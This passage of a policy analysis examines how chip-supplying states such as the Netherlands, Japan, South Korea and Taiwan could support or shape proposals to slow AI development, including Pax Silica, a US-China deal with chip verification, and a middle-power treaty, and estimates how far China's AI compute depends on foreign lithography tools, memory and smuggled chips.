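Critics of joint controls object that a group that decides by consensus can go no further than its most reluctant member allows. This problem is severe in the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty countries agree on lists of military and dual-use goods to control, because Russia is a member. The Dutch government's paper on EU controls describes how a veto can block changes that all 27 EU countries want.

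Pax Silica may have the problem too. The declaration printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* in December 2025 was tougher than the version the Lithuanian government later put on its website. In the first version, signatories wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies" and coordinate enforcement against "countries or entities of concern". The later version calls the dependencies "excessive" and doesn't mention countries of concern. This change is what one would expect as more cautious governments joined, though it may have had another cause.

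In practice, the Dutch government seeks agreement but acts without it when necessary. The Netherlands, Spain and Lithuania all introduced national controls when the multilateral groups couldn't agree. Under this approach, the common rules are a minimum that each country can add to.

That is a good reply for EUV machines, the strongest chokepoint, because only the Netherlands needs to act. It is weaker for etching and deposition tools, because buyers can turn to whichever country is least willing to refuse them. Consensus is therefore most necessary for these weaker chokepoints, where it is also harder to reach because more companies stand to lose sales.

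### From containing China to slowing down

Even if the supplier states keep cooperating against China, they might not support an American slowdown. The US government hasn't publicly asked them to, and their stated reasons for cooperating have little to do with AI safety. In 2022 the Dutch government set three aims for its chip controls: to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as foreign weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) gives economic security, investment, jobs and a stronger trading position as the reasons for joining.

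The US may not need its allies to agree with it about AI safety, as long as they keep restricting exports to China. A Dutch official who refuses an EUV licence because the Chinese military might benefit has the same reason to refuse it while American developers are slowing down.

This works only if the existing refusals are enough. CEPA's summary of its roundtable puts the American lead at roughly six to eight months under current controls, but Plan B needs at least a year. The US would probably have to ask for more refusals, perhaps including an end to DUV servicing, and the Dutch government would want to know what the extra sacrifice was for.

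A slowdown would also reduce what the allies get in return. Pax Silica's members say they will try to give trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology, and Anthropic expects a growing lead to attract allies. During a slowdown, the lead shrinks and the best new models arrive late or not at all. Allies have already faced limits on access. According to *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead* (Seth, 2026), the US briefly restricted foreign use of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in 2026, and Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, defended the restriction as a way to keep infrastructure safe.

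American diplomacy has also discouraged a slowdown. In June 2026 nearly three dozen countries signed a US-sponsored statement committing them to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A US government planning a slowdown would have to explain its change of policy to them.

Slowing AI work in allied countries would need a different kind of consent. If the slowdown applied only inside the United States, American companies could try to train models in Japanese or Gulf data centres, and European and Korean developers could carry on as before. Washington has authority over its own companies abroad, and it could limit foreign developers by refusing them chips. But the European Commission joined Pax Silica on the understanding that Europe's chip supply was guaranteed. Refusing chips to European developers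 would break that understanding just when the US needed the Dutch government to keep blocking ASML's sales to Chinese customers.

The Dutch government could then bargain for a guaranteed supply of chips, or for a say in how long the slowdown lasts. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which any actor can use its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. The Netherlands has such a position through ASML.

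## The view that supplier states should join an agreement with China

Both views described so far leave China out and require someone to keep denying it chips and the machines that make them for as long as the slowdown lasts. Other writers think this is a poor basis for a slowdown. They would instead slow AI development through an agreement with China, and the supplier states would help check that everyone complied.

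If the US slowed down alone, it would have to keep worrying about how fast everyone else was going. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that almost any lasting restraint requires countries to verify each other's restraint. Denying China chips may slow it down but doesn't let American officials see inside Chinese data centres.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a more theoretical argument. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states put their survival first. But if both assumptions are true, a race is very dangerous, because a state that is about to lose has a strong reason to attack. The paper calls this situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only because it can't be sure the other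 will. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If the paper is right, good information about China may be worth more to the US than a few extra months of lead.

### What Plan A asks of the supplier states

The most detailed proposal for an agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the US and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Its authors put the chance of something like this at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours.

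The deal starts with the chip supply, as Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments tell the few companies that design AI chips, and the few factories that make them, to sell only to licensed customers, and send auditors to check. The governments also locate the chips already sold. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and customer records help to trace the rest. The chips then go to data centres that the other side can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to become a serious threat. This is one reason the deal is meant to achieve its aims in about ten years.

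Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the deal begins between two countries but can't stay that way, because other countries also build AI and host large parts of the chip supply chain. In the scenario, the US and China consult these countries from the start, and within a year or two most major countries have joined the Consortium. Each member regulates its own companies and can see what the other members are doing.

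This would require Taiwan and South Korea to let auditors into TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix and account for where the output goes. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of a draft treaty, explains why that is practical. Most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably runs in only two or three plants. Inspectors can easily tell AI chips from phone chips, so they could leave the rest of TSMC's business alone. The Netherlands and Japan could presumably declare where their companies' machines are, so that inspectors would know where to look for advanced chips.

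The supplier states could also cut off a country that cheated. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries without certified AI regulation couldn't import advanced chips. Plan A's licences would make something similar possible, but Plan A relies on a more drastic penalty, the destruction of data centres. Each superpower builds its new ones where the other can destroy them without starting a war, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Withholding chips would be milder but would take longer to work, since the country that cheated would keep the chips it already had.

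Plan A wouldn't necessarily give China equal access to chips. Kokotajlo says the US would give up its lead in algorithms, because companies would have to publish their research, but would lock in some of its advantage in compute. The supplier states might therefore keep limiting China's supply, under terms China had accepted.

Supplier states would matter even more in some variants of the agreement. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, includes agreements that limit how many AI chips each country has or buys. Its best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about six times slower. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor from Lightcone, whose staff worked on the scenario, favours heavy restrictions on the supply of compute and thinks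 they might gain 15 to 30 years. Under such limits, TSMC and SK Hynix would have to turn down orders from American customers as well as Chinese ones, and their governments would surely want something in return.

### Why denial could make a later deal harder

Barnett thinks it is much easier to track new chips than to find ones that companies have already sold. A factory's operators know how many chips it made and who bought them. If a few known factories make nearly all the world's AI chips, a few teams of inspectors can count them.

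Denial could make chips harder to track in two ways. It gives China a reason to pay for its own machines, memory and factories even where the foreign versions are better, and the chips from those factories won't appear in any Taiwanese or South Korean company's records. It also creates a market for smuggled chips, which lack the records that investigators use to trace legally sold ones. Barnett classes either loss of tracking as difficult to reverse.

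If China makes a tenth of the world's AI processing power with its own chipmaking machines in a few years, and inspectors miss a fifth of that, the undetected chips would be 2% of the world total. Added to the 1.5% that inspectors are already expected to miss under Plan A, they would more than double the compute available to a secret project, which would then take less time to become dangerous.

This argument has limits, because an advanced chip factory is hard to hide and Alexander lists SMIC, along with TSMC and Intel, among the factories that auditors would enter. But inspectors would lose a second set of records if a Chinese factory used Chinese machines instead of ASML's. The Dutch government can find out how many ASML machines a factory bought, while for Chinese machines inspectors would have to rely on Chinese records and whatever intelligence agencies can discover.

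It is also unclear how much of China's effort is a response to being denied chips. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, writes that the Communist Party sees technological self-reliance as essential to its hold on power and to China's economy and military. Loosening the controls hasn't changed that view so far. According to the South China Morning Post's *China’s AI ascent leaves Trump stark choice*, the Chinese government responded to Nvidia's H20 chip with a security investigation that amounted to an import ban. It kept refusing Nvidia's chips when the US allowed sales of the more powerful H200, and in April 2026 DeepSeek announced that it was moving to Huawei's chips. Repealing the controls now might therefore do little to keep China in the foreign supply chain, which makes the timing argument a better reason to negotiate soon than to drop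 the controls.

Kokotajlo thinks the controls have probably made a deal less likely. He gives little weight to Chinese resentment, since the two countries are adversaries anyway, and worries more about smuggling. Suppose both governments wanted a deal, but China couldn't account for some of the chips on its territory. Chinese officials would truthfully say they didn't know where the chips were, American officials would suspect a secret project, and the deal would fail. For a deal, it matters more that the Chinese government knows where its chips are than that the US does.

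Kokotajlo therefore advises either enforcing the controls or repealing them. Either would reduce smuggling, since strict enforcement keeps the chips out and repeal lets Chinese companies buy them openly. But strict enforcement gives China more reason to build its own supply chain, while repeal immediately gives it more compute. His advice addresses the problem of the missing chips but not that of a separate Chinese supply chain. The CEPA participants who wanted ASML to keep servicing older machines in China were suggesting a middle course, in which China would be short of the best machines but would still use some that foreigners could see.

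### Using the supply chain to restrain both sides

In Plan A, the superpowers make the deal and the other countries join it. Some writers instead want middle powers, countries with economic weight but little chance of building the most advanced AI themselves, to start an agreement without the superpowers.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty whose members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a non-member did increasingly dangerous AI research, the members would jointly escalate from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. The treaty would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. As more countries joined,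 each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining too, and the one left outside would face the rest of the world alone.

The hardware controls would be weak without the supplier states, because the US could keep buying from any that stayed out. But the four supplier states could not launch the treaty alone. They have less than 3% of the world's population, so they would need India or many other countries as well.

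The proposal also admits that this leverage may not last. Once a superpower thinks superintelligence is close, it may accept complete isolation for a while in the hope of winning everything. It would still have the chips it had already bought.

Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting...* starts from a different kind of leverage, the US's need for these countries in order to beat China. They would use it mainly to secure access to the best American AI. If the US refused, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, an idea that Forethought calls "pretty far outside the Overton window" (the range of policies that people take seriously). If the US seemed to be heading for total dominance, they should first demand a pause or slowdown. Forethought expects that the US might refuse, and that the demand would carry less weight the later it came, as the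 US pulled further ahead.

That threat would be especially strong during a US-led slowdown, when better-equipped Chinese competitors would harm the US most. But a supplier state that carried it out would speed up China's AI development, which would undermine the goal of restraining both sides. The treaty avoids this problem because its members withhold hardware from every country that refuses to join.

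Taiwan probably couldn't do either, because it depends on American weapons and, if China attacked, perhaps on American forces. The Stimson Center describes its chip industry as a "silicon shield", because it gives the US a strong interest in the island's security. Taiwan would weaken that shield by withholding chips, and a threat to supply them to China, its main enemy, would be hard to believe. Japan and South Korea host American troops and have to worry about China and North Korea. They can turn down particular American requests, but joining an embargo against the US is a much bigger step. The Netherlands has the most freedom to act, since nobody else can supply EUV machines and the EU could help it resist American pressure. But it relies on the US through NATO and would take a serious risk by acting alone.

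Chatham House describes a more cautious strategy, in which a middle power commits to one superpower in exchange for security and guaranteed access to AI. Such countries don't build alliances with other middle powers that could give them leverage over the US and China. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have moved some way in this direction by joining Pax Silica. The treaty proposal calls this strategy the "Vassal's Wager", because a country backs a superpower and hopes the superpower will respect its sovereignty after winning. American protection would not help if the US lost control of its own AI. This is a good reason for the supplier states to want a treaty, but it doesn't make signing first any safer. To lower that risk, the proposal has members wait until the coalition is large and then impose penalties together, so that no single country takes all the retaliation.

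### Whether the suppliers and China would sign

Friedman accuses Plan A of treating Canada and Mongolia as "strategically convenient geography", and he makes the same complaint about how it treats countries in the supply chain. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and leverage, and would bargain over sovereignty, access to technology, exemptions, security guarantees and industrial profits. He thinks the scenario assumes these conflicts away when it calls worldwide participation "surprisingly easy".

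Alexander's account supports the charge. He says that every important chip company and factory is in the US, China or "client states kept on very short leashes", and that other countries would join as observers without much of a vote. He adds that their participation isn't strictly necessary. This last claim seems wrong for Taiwan, since the plan puts Chinese auditors inside TSMC.

Kokotajlo's version is more respectful because it includes the supply-chain countries in consultations from the start, but he admits that he and his colleagues "handwave" over the negotiations and how much power each country gets. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz responds to doubts that Canadian voters would accept Chinese data centres by saying that hosting them wouldn't be an especially hard part of the plan if the economics worked. Money might persuade Canada, but it probably wouldn't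 be enough for Taiwan, which would have to let in inspectors from a government that claims the island.

China's own motive for a deal is also weak at present. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take the loss of control over AI very seriously and believe that time is on their side. While that remains so, he doesn't expect them to want a deal. He thinks this could change if incidents persuade them that the risks are real, or if they realise that the American advantage in compute will keep them behind.

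*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China would want an agreement. The US lead in AI models is perhaps eight months, while China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. A rising and confident country may not think it needs one of the most intrusive agreements in history to save itself. Kokotajlo replied that if China did catch up, the US would have more reason to want a deal. He also told 80,000 Hours that in about 100 war games his group has run, players often had the US and China agree to shut AI down, usually too late. The war games are modest evidence about real governments, but they suggest that positions could change quickly in a crisis.

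Supporters of export controls can also use Kokotajlo's argument. If China will negotiate only once it sees that it can't catch up, then denying it chips is what gets it to negotiate. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) quotes the hope that isolated adversaries will eventually be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world", and calls this a misreading of how superpowers behave. If the Chinese government believed that American companies were close to human-level AI with chips made in Taiwan, it might attack Taiwan when it otherwise wouldn't. The essay also argues that the controls have blocked progress on a global safety regime, which can't work without China.

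Neither side has shown that it is right about how Chinese leaders would react. But Plan A does seem to need supplier states to refuse China some sales, because Kokotajlo's second motive depends on an American compute advantage that those refusals help maintain. A bigger advantage also makes the US less interested in a deal, and Kokotajlo already thinks the US is probably less likely than China to want one. Friedman sees the same difficulty in the terms, since the US would object to a deal that let China catch up, and China would regard one that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

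Friedman would start smaller, with limited inspections of declared civilian data centres, crisis hotlines and "conditional export-control relief". China would regain access to some chips or machines in return for verifiable obligations, and would lose that access if it broke the terms. The US couldn't offer Dutch or Japanese machines on its own, so those two governments would have to keep their controls until the talks succeeded, lift them on the agreed schedule, and be ready to reimpose them.

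## What China cannot yet make without allied suppliers

All three views assume that China would move faster if it could buy more from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. How much faster depends on what Chinese companies can already make. They can design a respectable AI processor and manufacture it in large numbers, but they still need foreign lithography machines to print it, and they can't yet make nearly enough of the memory it needs.

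China's shortfall in AI chips is large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so researchers compare output in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. By this measure, the estimates are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei at just under 4% of Nvidia's total, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. The 4% figure is in line with the projection that Anthropic cites. The Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites an estimate of 1–2%, measured against all American production rather than Nvidia's alone.

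Huawei's chips probably trail Nvidia's by more than the difference in peak speed, because Huawei's software is less mature and developers get less out of the chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia when even Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a training run. The software problem has nothing to do with allied suppliers, so Huawei's dependence on them can't explain the whole gap.

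### Printing fine circuits without EUV

Light can print lines only so fine. Engineers estimate the limit with a short formula:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the process but can't fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, called immersion, which raises the aperture to 1.35. The smallest half-pitch they can print in one exposure is therefore 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. A standard EUV machine uses 13.5-nanometre light with an aperture of 0.33, for a limit of about 10 nanometres. The finest lines in a 7-nanometre chip need a half-pitch of roughly 15 to 20 nanometres, which is too small for a single DUV exposure.

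A chipmaker without EUV therefore prints the layer in several steps. It can expose and etch every other line, recoat the wafer, shift the pattern slightly and expose the lines in between. Or it can print widely spaced lines, deposit a thin film on their sides and remove the lines, which leaves two thin walls in place of each line. Repeating the process leaves four. TSMC showed that this approach works by making its first 7-nanometre chips with DUV.

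Replacing one EUV exposure with several DUV exposures takes more machine time and spoils more chips, though. Suppose a chip needs 60 exposures with EUV, and ten of them each become four exposures with DUV. The total rises to 90, so the same number of machine-hours produces a third fewer wafers. Each extra pass is also another chance for dust to land or for the pattern to be a few nanometres out of place. If each of the 30 extra passes spoils 1% of the chips, about 74% survive them all. Together, the lost machine time and the lower yield (the share of chips that work) leave the factory with about half as many good chips.

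SMIC has got further with DUV than many people expected. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia is using for its Rubin chips, fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should be about 20% denser, but TSMC is also moving to finer processes, and Epoch AI expects it to keep a twofold advantage through 2030. Allen cites a report that SMIC ordered an EUV machine in April 2018, before the US blocked the sale. He thinks Chinese chipmakers with such machines could by now match or nearly match the world's best.

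SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the processors SMIC makes for one of Huawei's phones work. That processor is small, at 137 square millimetres. A larger chip is more likely to contain a defect, and yield falls exponentially with area. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre processors would work.

Huawei seems to have responded to low yields by using smaller pieces of silicon. Its main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 uses two of about 400. On Epoch AI's assumption, the yield at SMIC would be about 18% for the larger size and 35% for the smaller. Real losses are probably lower, since a chipmaker can often switch off the damaged part of an AI processor and sell the rest. But Huawei still gives up a lot of computing power per chip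 to get a tolerable yield.

### China's own lithography machines

*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has started producing its own immersion DUV machines, the older kind, with limited commercial use to follow. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts the target at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. To replace ASML's machines, the Chinese ones would also have to match them in speed and alignment.

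EUV is much further off. A machine makes EUV light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and must steer it with mirrors in a vacuum because air and glass absorb it. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV lithography. James writes that a Chinese prototype exists but had made no chips as of August. Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) was similarly sceptical in October.

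A Chinese start-up has demonstrated a 15-watt EUV light source with 90% Chinese components, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The sources in ASML's production machines deliver several hundred watts. A wafer needs a certain dose of light, so a source with a twentieth of the power takes about twenty times as long to expose it. ASML shipped its first EUV research machines in 2006, but chipmakers didn't use EUV in mass production until about 2019. China may be quicker, since it knows the method works and can hire people who have used it. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese advanced lithography until after 2030.

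### The machines around the scanner

Printing a layer in several passes also takes more of the other machines, because each pass needs another coat of light-sensitive film, another round of developing, and usually more etching and deposition. A factory that can't buy EUV machines therefore has to buy more coaters, and Tokyo Electron makes nine out of ten of them.

Chinese toolmakers have done best in etching and deposition. James reports that they now outsell KLA in both, though this is a weak comparison because KLA, an American company, mainly sells inspection equipment. Chinese companies have probably reduced the 90% share of the equipment market that the US government credited to American, Japanese and Dutch companies in 2023. But Chinese factories still buy heavily from foreign toolmakers, which they presumably wouldn't do if Chinese tools were good enough.

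A 2024 Bernstein Research review, described by Allen, found that China would probably beat the targets it set in 2015 for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. The difficulty of making a product predicted China's progress better than whether the US had restricted it. For instance, China came to dominate the machines for making solar cells, which are simpler relatives of chipmaking tools, without facing any export controls.

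China struggles to make its own etching tools because the work is technically difficult, not because other countries refuse to sell it theirs. Selling China the tools probably wouldn't end its efforts to make them, either. Allen notes that in 2019, before any major US controls applied to it, the Chinese storage-chip maker Yangtze Memory had more than 800 people working to remove American technology from its supply chain. The supplier states matter because, as long as Chinese toolmakers lag for technical reasons, Chinese chipmakers have to buy abroad or go without.

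Huawei is also trying to get around its lack of EUV by stacking two layers of processor, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The circuits stay coarse, but twice as many fit in the same area. Huawei reports 54% more transistors per unit area in its 2026 phone chip. Its AI chips aren't due to use the technique until 2030, and yield is a serious obstacle because both layers have to work. At the 12% yield above, only about one in seventy pairs of large processors would be good, even before bonding failures.

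Export controls on the machines for this stacking are uneven. Epoch AI lists the Austrian company EV Group as the key supplier of machines that bond whole wafers, and the Dutch company Besi and the American company Applied Materials as the key suppliers of machines that bond individual chips. None of these machines is under export control. Besi made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. Lam Research in the US faces controls on the etching tools that cut vertical channels through a chip, but Tokyo Electron doesn't, so Chinese factories can still order this kind of tool from Japan.

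### Keeping the machines running

Chinese factories already have hundreds of ASML's DUV machines, which refusing new sales wouldn't affect. Withdrawing engineers and spare parts could, though not immediately, because the machines' laser and optical parts wear out with use and each pattern has to land within a few nanometres of the one below. Any drift in alignment does the most harm in factories that print a layer in four exposures, because the errors add up. The extra exposures also wear out the machines faster.

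The decline would probably be gradual. A factory would first lose the ability to print the most demanding chip layers, and it could move worn machines to simpler chips and strip some of them for parts. With a good stock of spares and local engineers trained by ASML, it might keep going for months, perhaps longer. Chinese companies would meanwhile try to copy the parts. Cutting off servicing would therefore put less pressure on China in the first weeks than its supporters sometimes imply, but the pressure would grow over the year or more that Plan B requires.

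Industry sources told Allen that before October 2022, toolmakers' staff sometimes did contract research on advanced chipmaking for Chinese clients, in addition to repairing machines. When Allen testified, American companies could still legally help Chinese factories that make older kinds of chips, and he saw reason to suspect that some customers had lied about what they were making to get advice on advanced chips. If so, ending the help could slow SMIC's work on its next manufacturing process as well as let its current machines deteriorate.

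### What Huawei lost in 2020

Before 2020, TSMC made Huawei's best chips, so Huawei didn't need Chinese factories for them. In August 2018 Huawei launched a 7-nanometre phone processor, only weeks behind Apple. Its first Ascend AI chip, also made by TSMC at 7 nanometres, came out in mid-2019. Nvidia didn't sell a 7-nanometre AI chip until 2020. Then the US government tightened its restrictions, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei.

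Allen says the timing was especially bad for Huawei because the Chinese Communist Party had just ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to stop using foreign technology within three years. This gave Huawei a huge captive market that it couldn't supply. Huawei also lost access to TSMC's later processes and had to redesign its chips for a factory that was still learning to make them.

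By 2026 Huawei was about four years behind Nvidia. The Ascend 950 has half the arithmetic speed of the H100 at 8-bit precision, which is common in AI work. Nvidia's current B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950 at 4-bit precision. Huawei's lack of access to TSMC explains only part of this gap. The B300 has about twice as much processor silicon, which accounts for roughly a factor of two. The remaining factor of three or so comes from denser transistors, higher power, faster clocks and better design. TSMC could help Huawei with the transistors and make larger processors practical, but Huawei would have to improve its designs on its own.

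Huawei also got around the cut-off in 2024 by obtaining about $500 million worth of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers through another company, Sophgo. For a year or two, China's leading home-made AI chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C, relied on Taiwanese and South Korean parts. A teardown found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected in 2025 that the stock of TSMC processors would run out within nine months.

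### Why memory runs out first

Processors are no longer the main limit on Huawei's output. SemiAnalysis puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, which it calls a conservative estimate. A wafer has room for about 140 of the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre processors, and at a 35% yield about 50 work. Each chip needs two, so 1.5 million chips would take 60,000 wafers, or about one month of SMIC's 2026 capacity.

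High-bandwidth memory is scarcer. To make it, a manufacturer etches thousands of tiny vertical holes through ordinary memory chips, fills them with copper, grinds the chips to a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, and stacks eight or twelve of them. The copper carries signals between the chips. One bad chip can ruin the stack. If each chip had a 95% chance of surviving the process, 66% of eight-chip stacks and 54% of twelve-chip stacks would work.

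Huawei can use ordinary low-power memory, the kind found in phones, instead of high-bandwidth memory, but this makes its chips slower. It sells two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same processors. The version with high-bandwidth memory moves 4 terabytes of data a second, and the one without it moves 1.6. The slower version is good enough for reading a user's question, which takes a lot of calculation for each piece of data. It is much worse at writing the answer, because the chip has to fetch the model's data again for every word or so. Even these slower chips seem to be in short supply, since their price rose from around 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 later, according to TrendForce.

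China's best hope for memory is CXMT, its largest maker of memory chips. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reports that CXMT sent Huawei samples of HBM3, a generation behind the leaders, in 2025. Analysts thought then that the company was three to four years behind. Later reports conflict. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* quotes industry sources who thought CXMT was still testing HBM3 and unlikely to mass-produce it in 2026. TrendForce cites a report that CXMT has started making the next version, HBM3E, on a small scale and plans a big expansion in 2027. Both could be true if CXMT can make good memory stacks but not yet in large numbers.

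### A year of Chinese memory, in chips

Epoch AI's model of how this affects Huawei in 2026 starts from a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will increase its wafers for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. A smaller company, XMC, makes about a tenth as much and sells all of it to Huawei.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 30,000 wafers a month for twelve months | 360,000 wafers |
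| Divide by four, because CXMT reaches that rate only in December and a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip | 90,000 wafers |
| Huawei's 75% share, plus 9,000 wafers from XMC | 76,500 wafers |
| 100 memory chips per wafer that survive to the end | 7.65 million memory chips |
| Divide by 32 (four stacks of eight in each Ascend 950) | About 239,000 AI chips |

Epoch AI's own median is 240,000 AI chips. The figure of a hundred memory chips per wafer is a round number chosen to fit that median. It is low, since a wafer holds several hundred, but new production lines lose many of them to defects, stacking and packaging. If CXMT got two hundred per wafer, Huawei could make almost 480,000 AI chips from the same number of wafers. If Huawei used stacks of twelve memory chips, as it plans to for the version with more memory, it could make only about 160,000.

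At half an H100 each, 240,000 chips are equivalent to about 120,000 H100s, or 0.5% of Nvidia's output for the year. If the pessimistic reports about CXMT are right, the true number is lower.

Epoch AI expects 750,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips to use the slower memory and another 510,000 to use foreign high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies either smuggled in the foreign memory or bought it before the US restricted it at the end of 2024, by which time they had stockpiled about 13 million stacks. The chips that use it account for roughly two-fifths of Huawei's computing power in 2026, so South Korean factories still contribute a good deal to Chinese AI.

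That stockpile should run out during 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese memory alone, or 1% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still reach only 11%.

These forecasts depend on CXMT's expansion, which could go faster than expected. Epoch AI roughly calculates that, if Chinese memory production in 2030 is at the optimistic end, Huawei would get 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, perhaps eighteen times its total from all sources in 2026. Memory would then hold Huawei back less than it does now, and the coarse circuits that SMIC prints with DUV would hold it back more. So South Korea's refusals matter most over the next couple of years, and Dutch refusals to sell EUV machines matter more towards 2030. CXMT also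 needs etching, deposition and grinding machines to expand, many of them Japanese or American.

### Where China's AI compute comes from

Huawei's output is only part of what Chinese developers use. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total from company filings, court cases and reports of data centre deals. Its median estimate was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than an eighth of the world's total, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion ChinaTalk article worked backwards from what Chinese models would need for training and use, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Its writer warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

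| Source of compute | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range | Who could restrict more of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | The supplier states and the US, through machines, memory and foundries |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | The US, through licences |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | The US and the countries that smugglers pass through |
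| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | The US and the countries with the data centres |

More than half of China's home-made total consists of the Ascend 910C, which uses TSMC processors and South Korean memory. Epoch AI writes that, not counting smuggled and rented chips, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power, but Huawei did so partly with Taiwanese and South Korean components.

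A newer estimate from the Institute for Progress, the think tank behind the 1–2% figure for Huawei, put China's total compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, according to 정 (2026), in *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. About 24% of that came from renting abroad and 22% from smuggling, which leaves about 2.5 million for domestic and legally bought chips. ChinaTalk's figures for those two categories, plus Huawei's production for 2026, come to a little over 2.2 million before adding other Chinese designers, so the two estimates are reasonably consistent.

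Legal purchases have nearly stopped. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have entered mainland China since the US allowed their sale in December 2025. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so these add less than 1% to China's total. As the previous section described, the number is low more because China is reluctant to let the chips in than because the US has refused sales.

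Smuggling is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. The first adds up the chips reported smuggled in court cases and the news, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each seemed to sell. The two methods together give a median of 660,000 by the end of 2025, about 50% higher than ChinaTalk's figure, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about the share of smuggling that investigators catch, which could be anywhere from a tenth to four-fifths.

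Trade records offer some independent support. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of computer servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Two countries' customs records often differ for innocent reasons, but a sixfold gap is rare.

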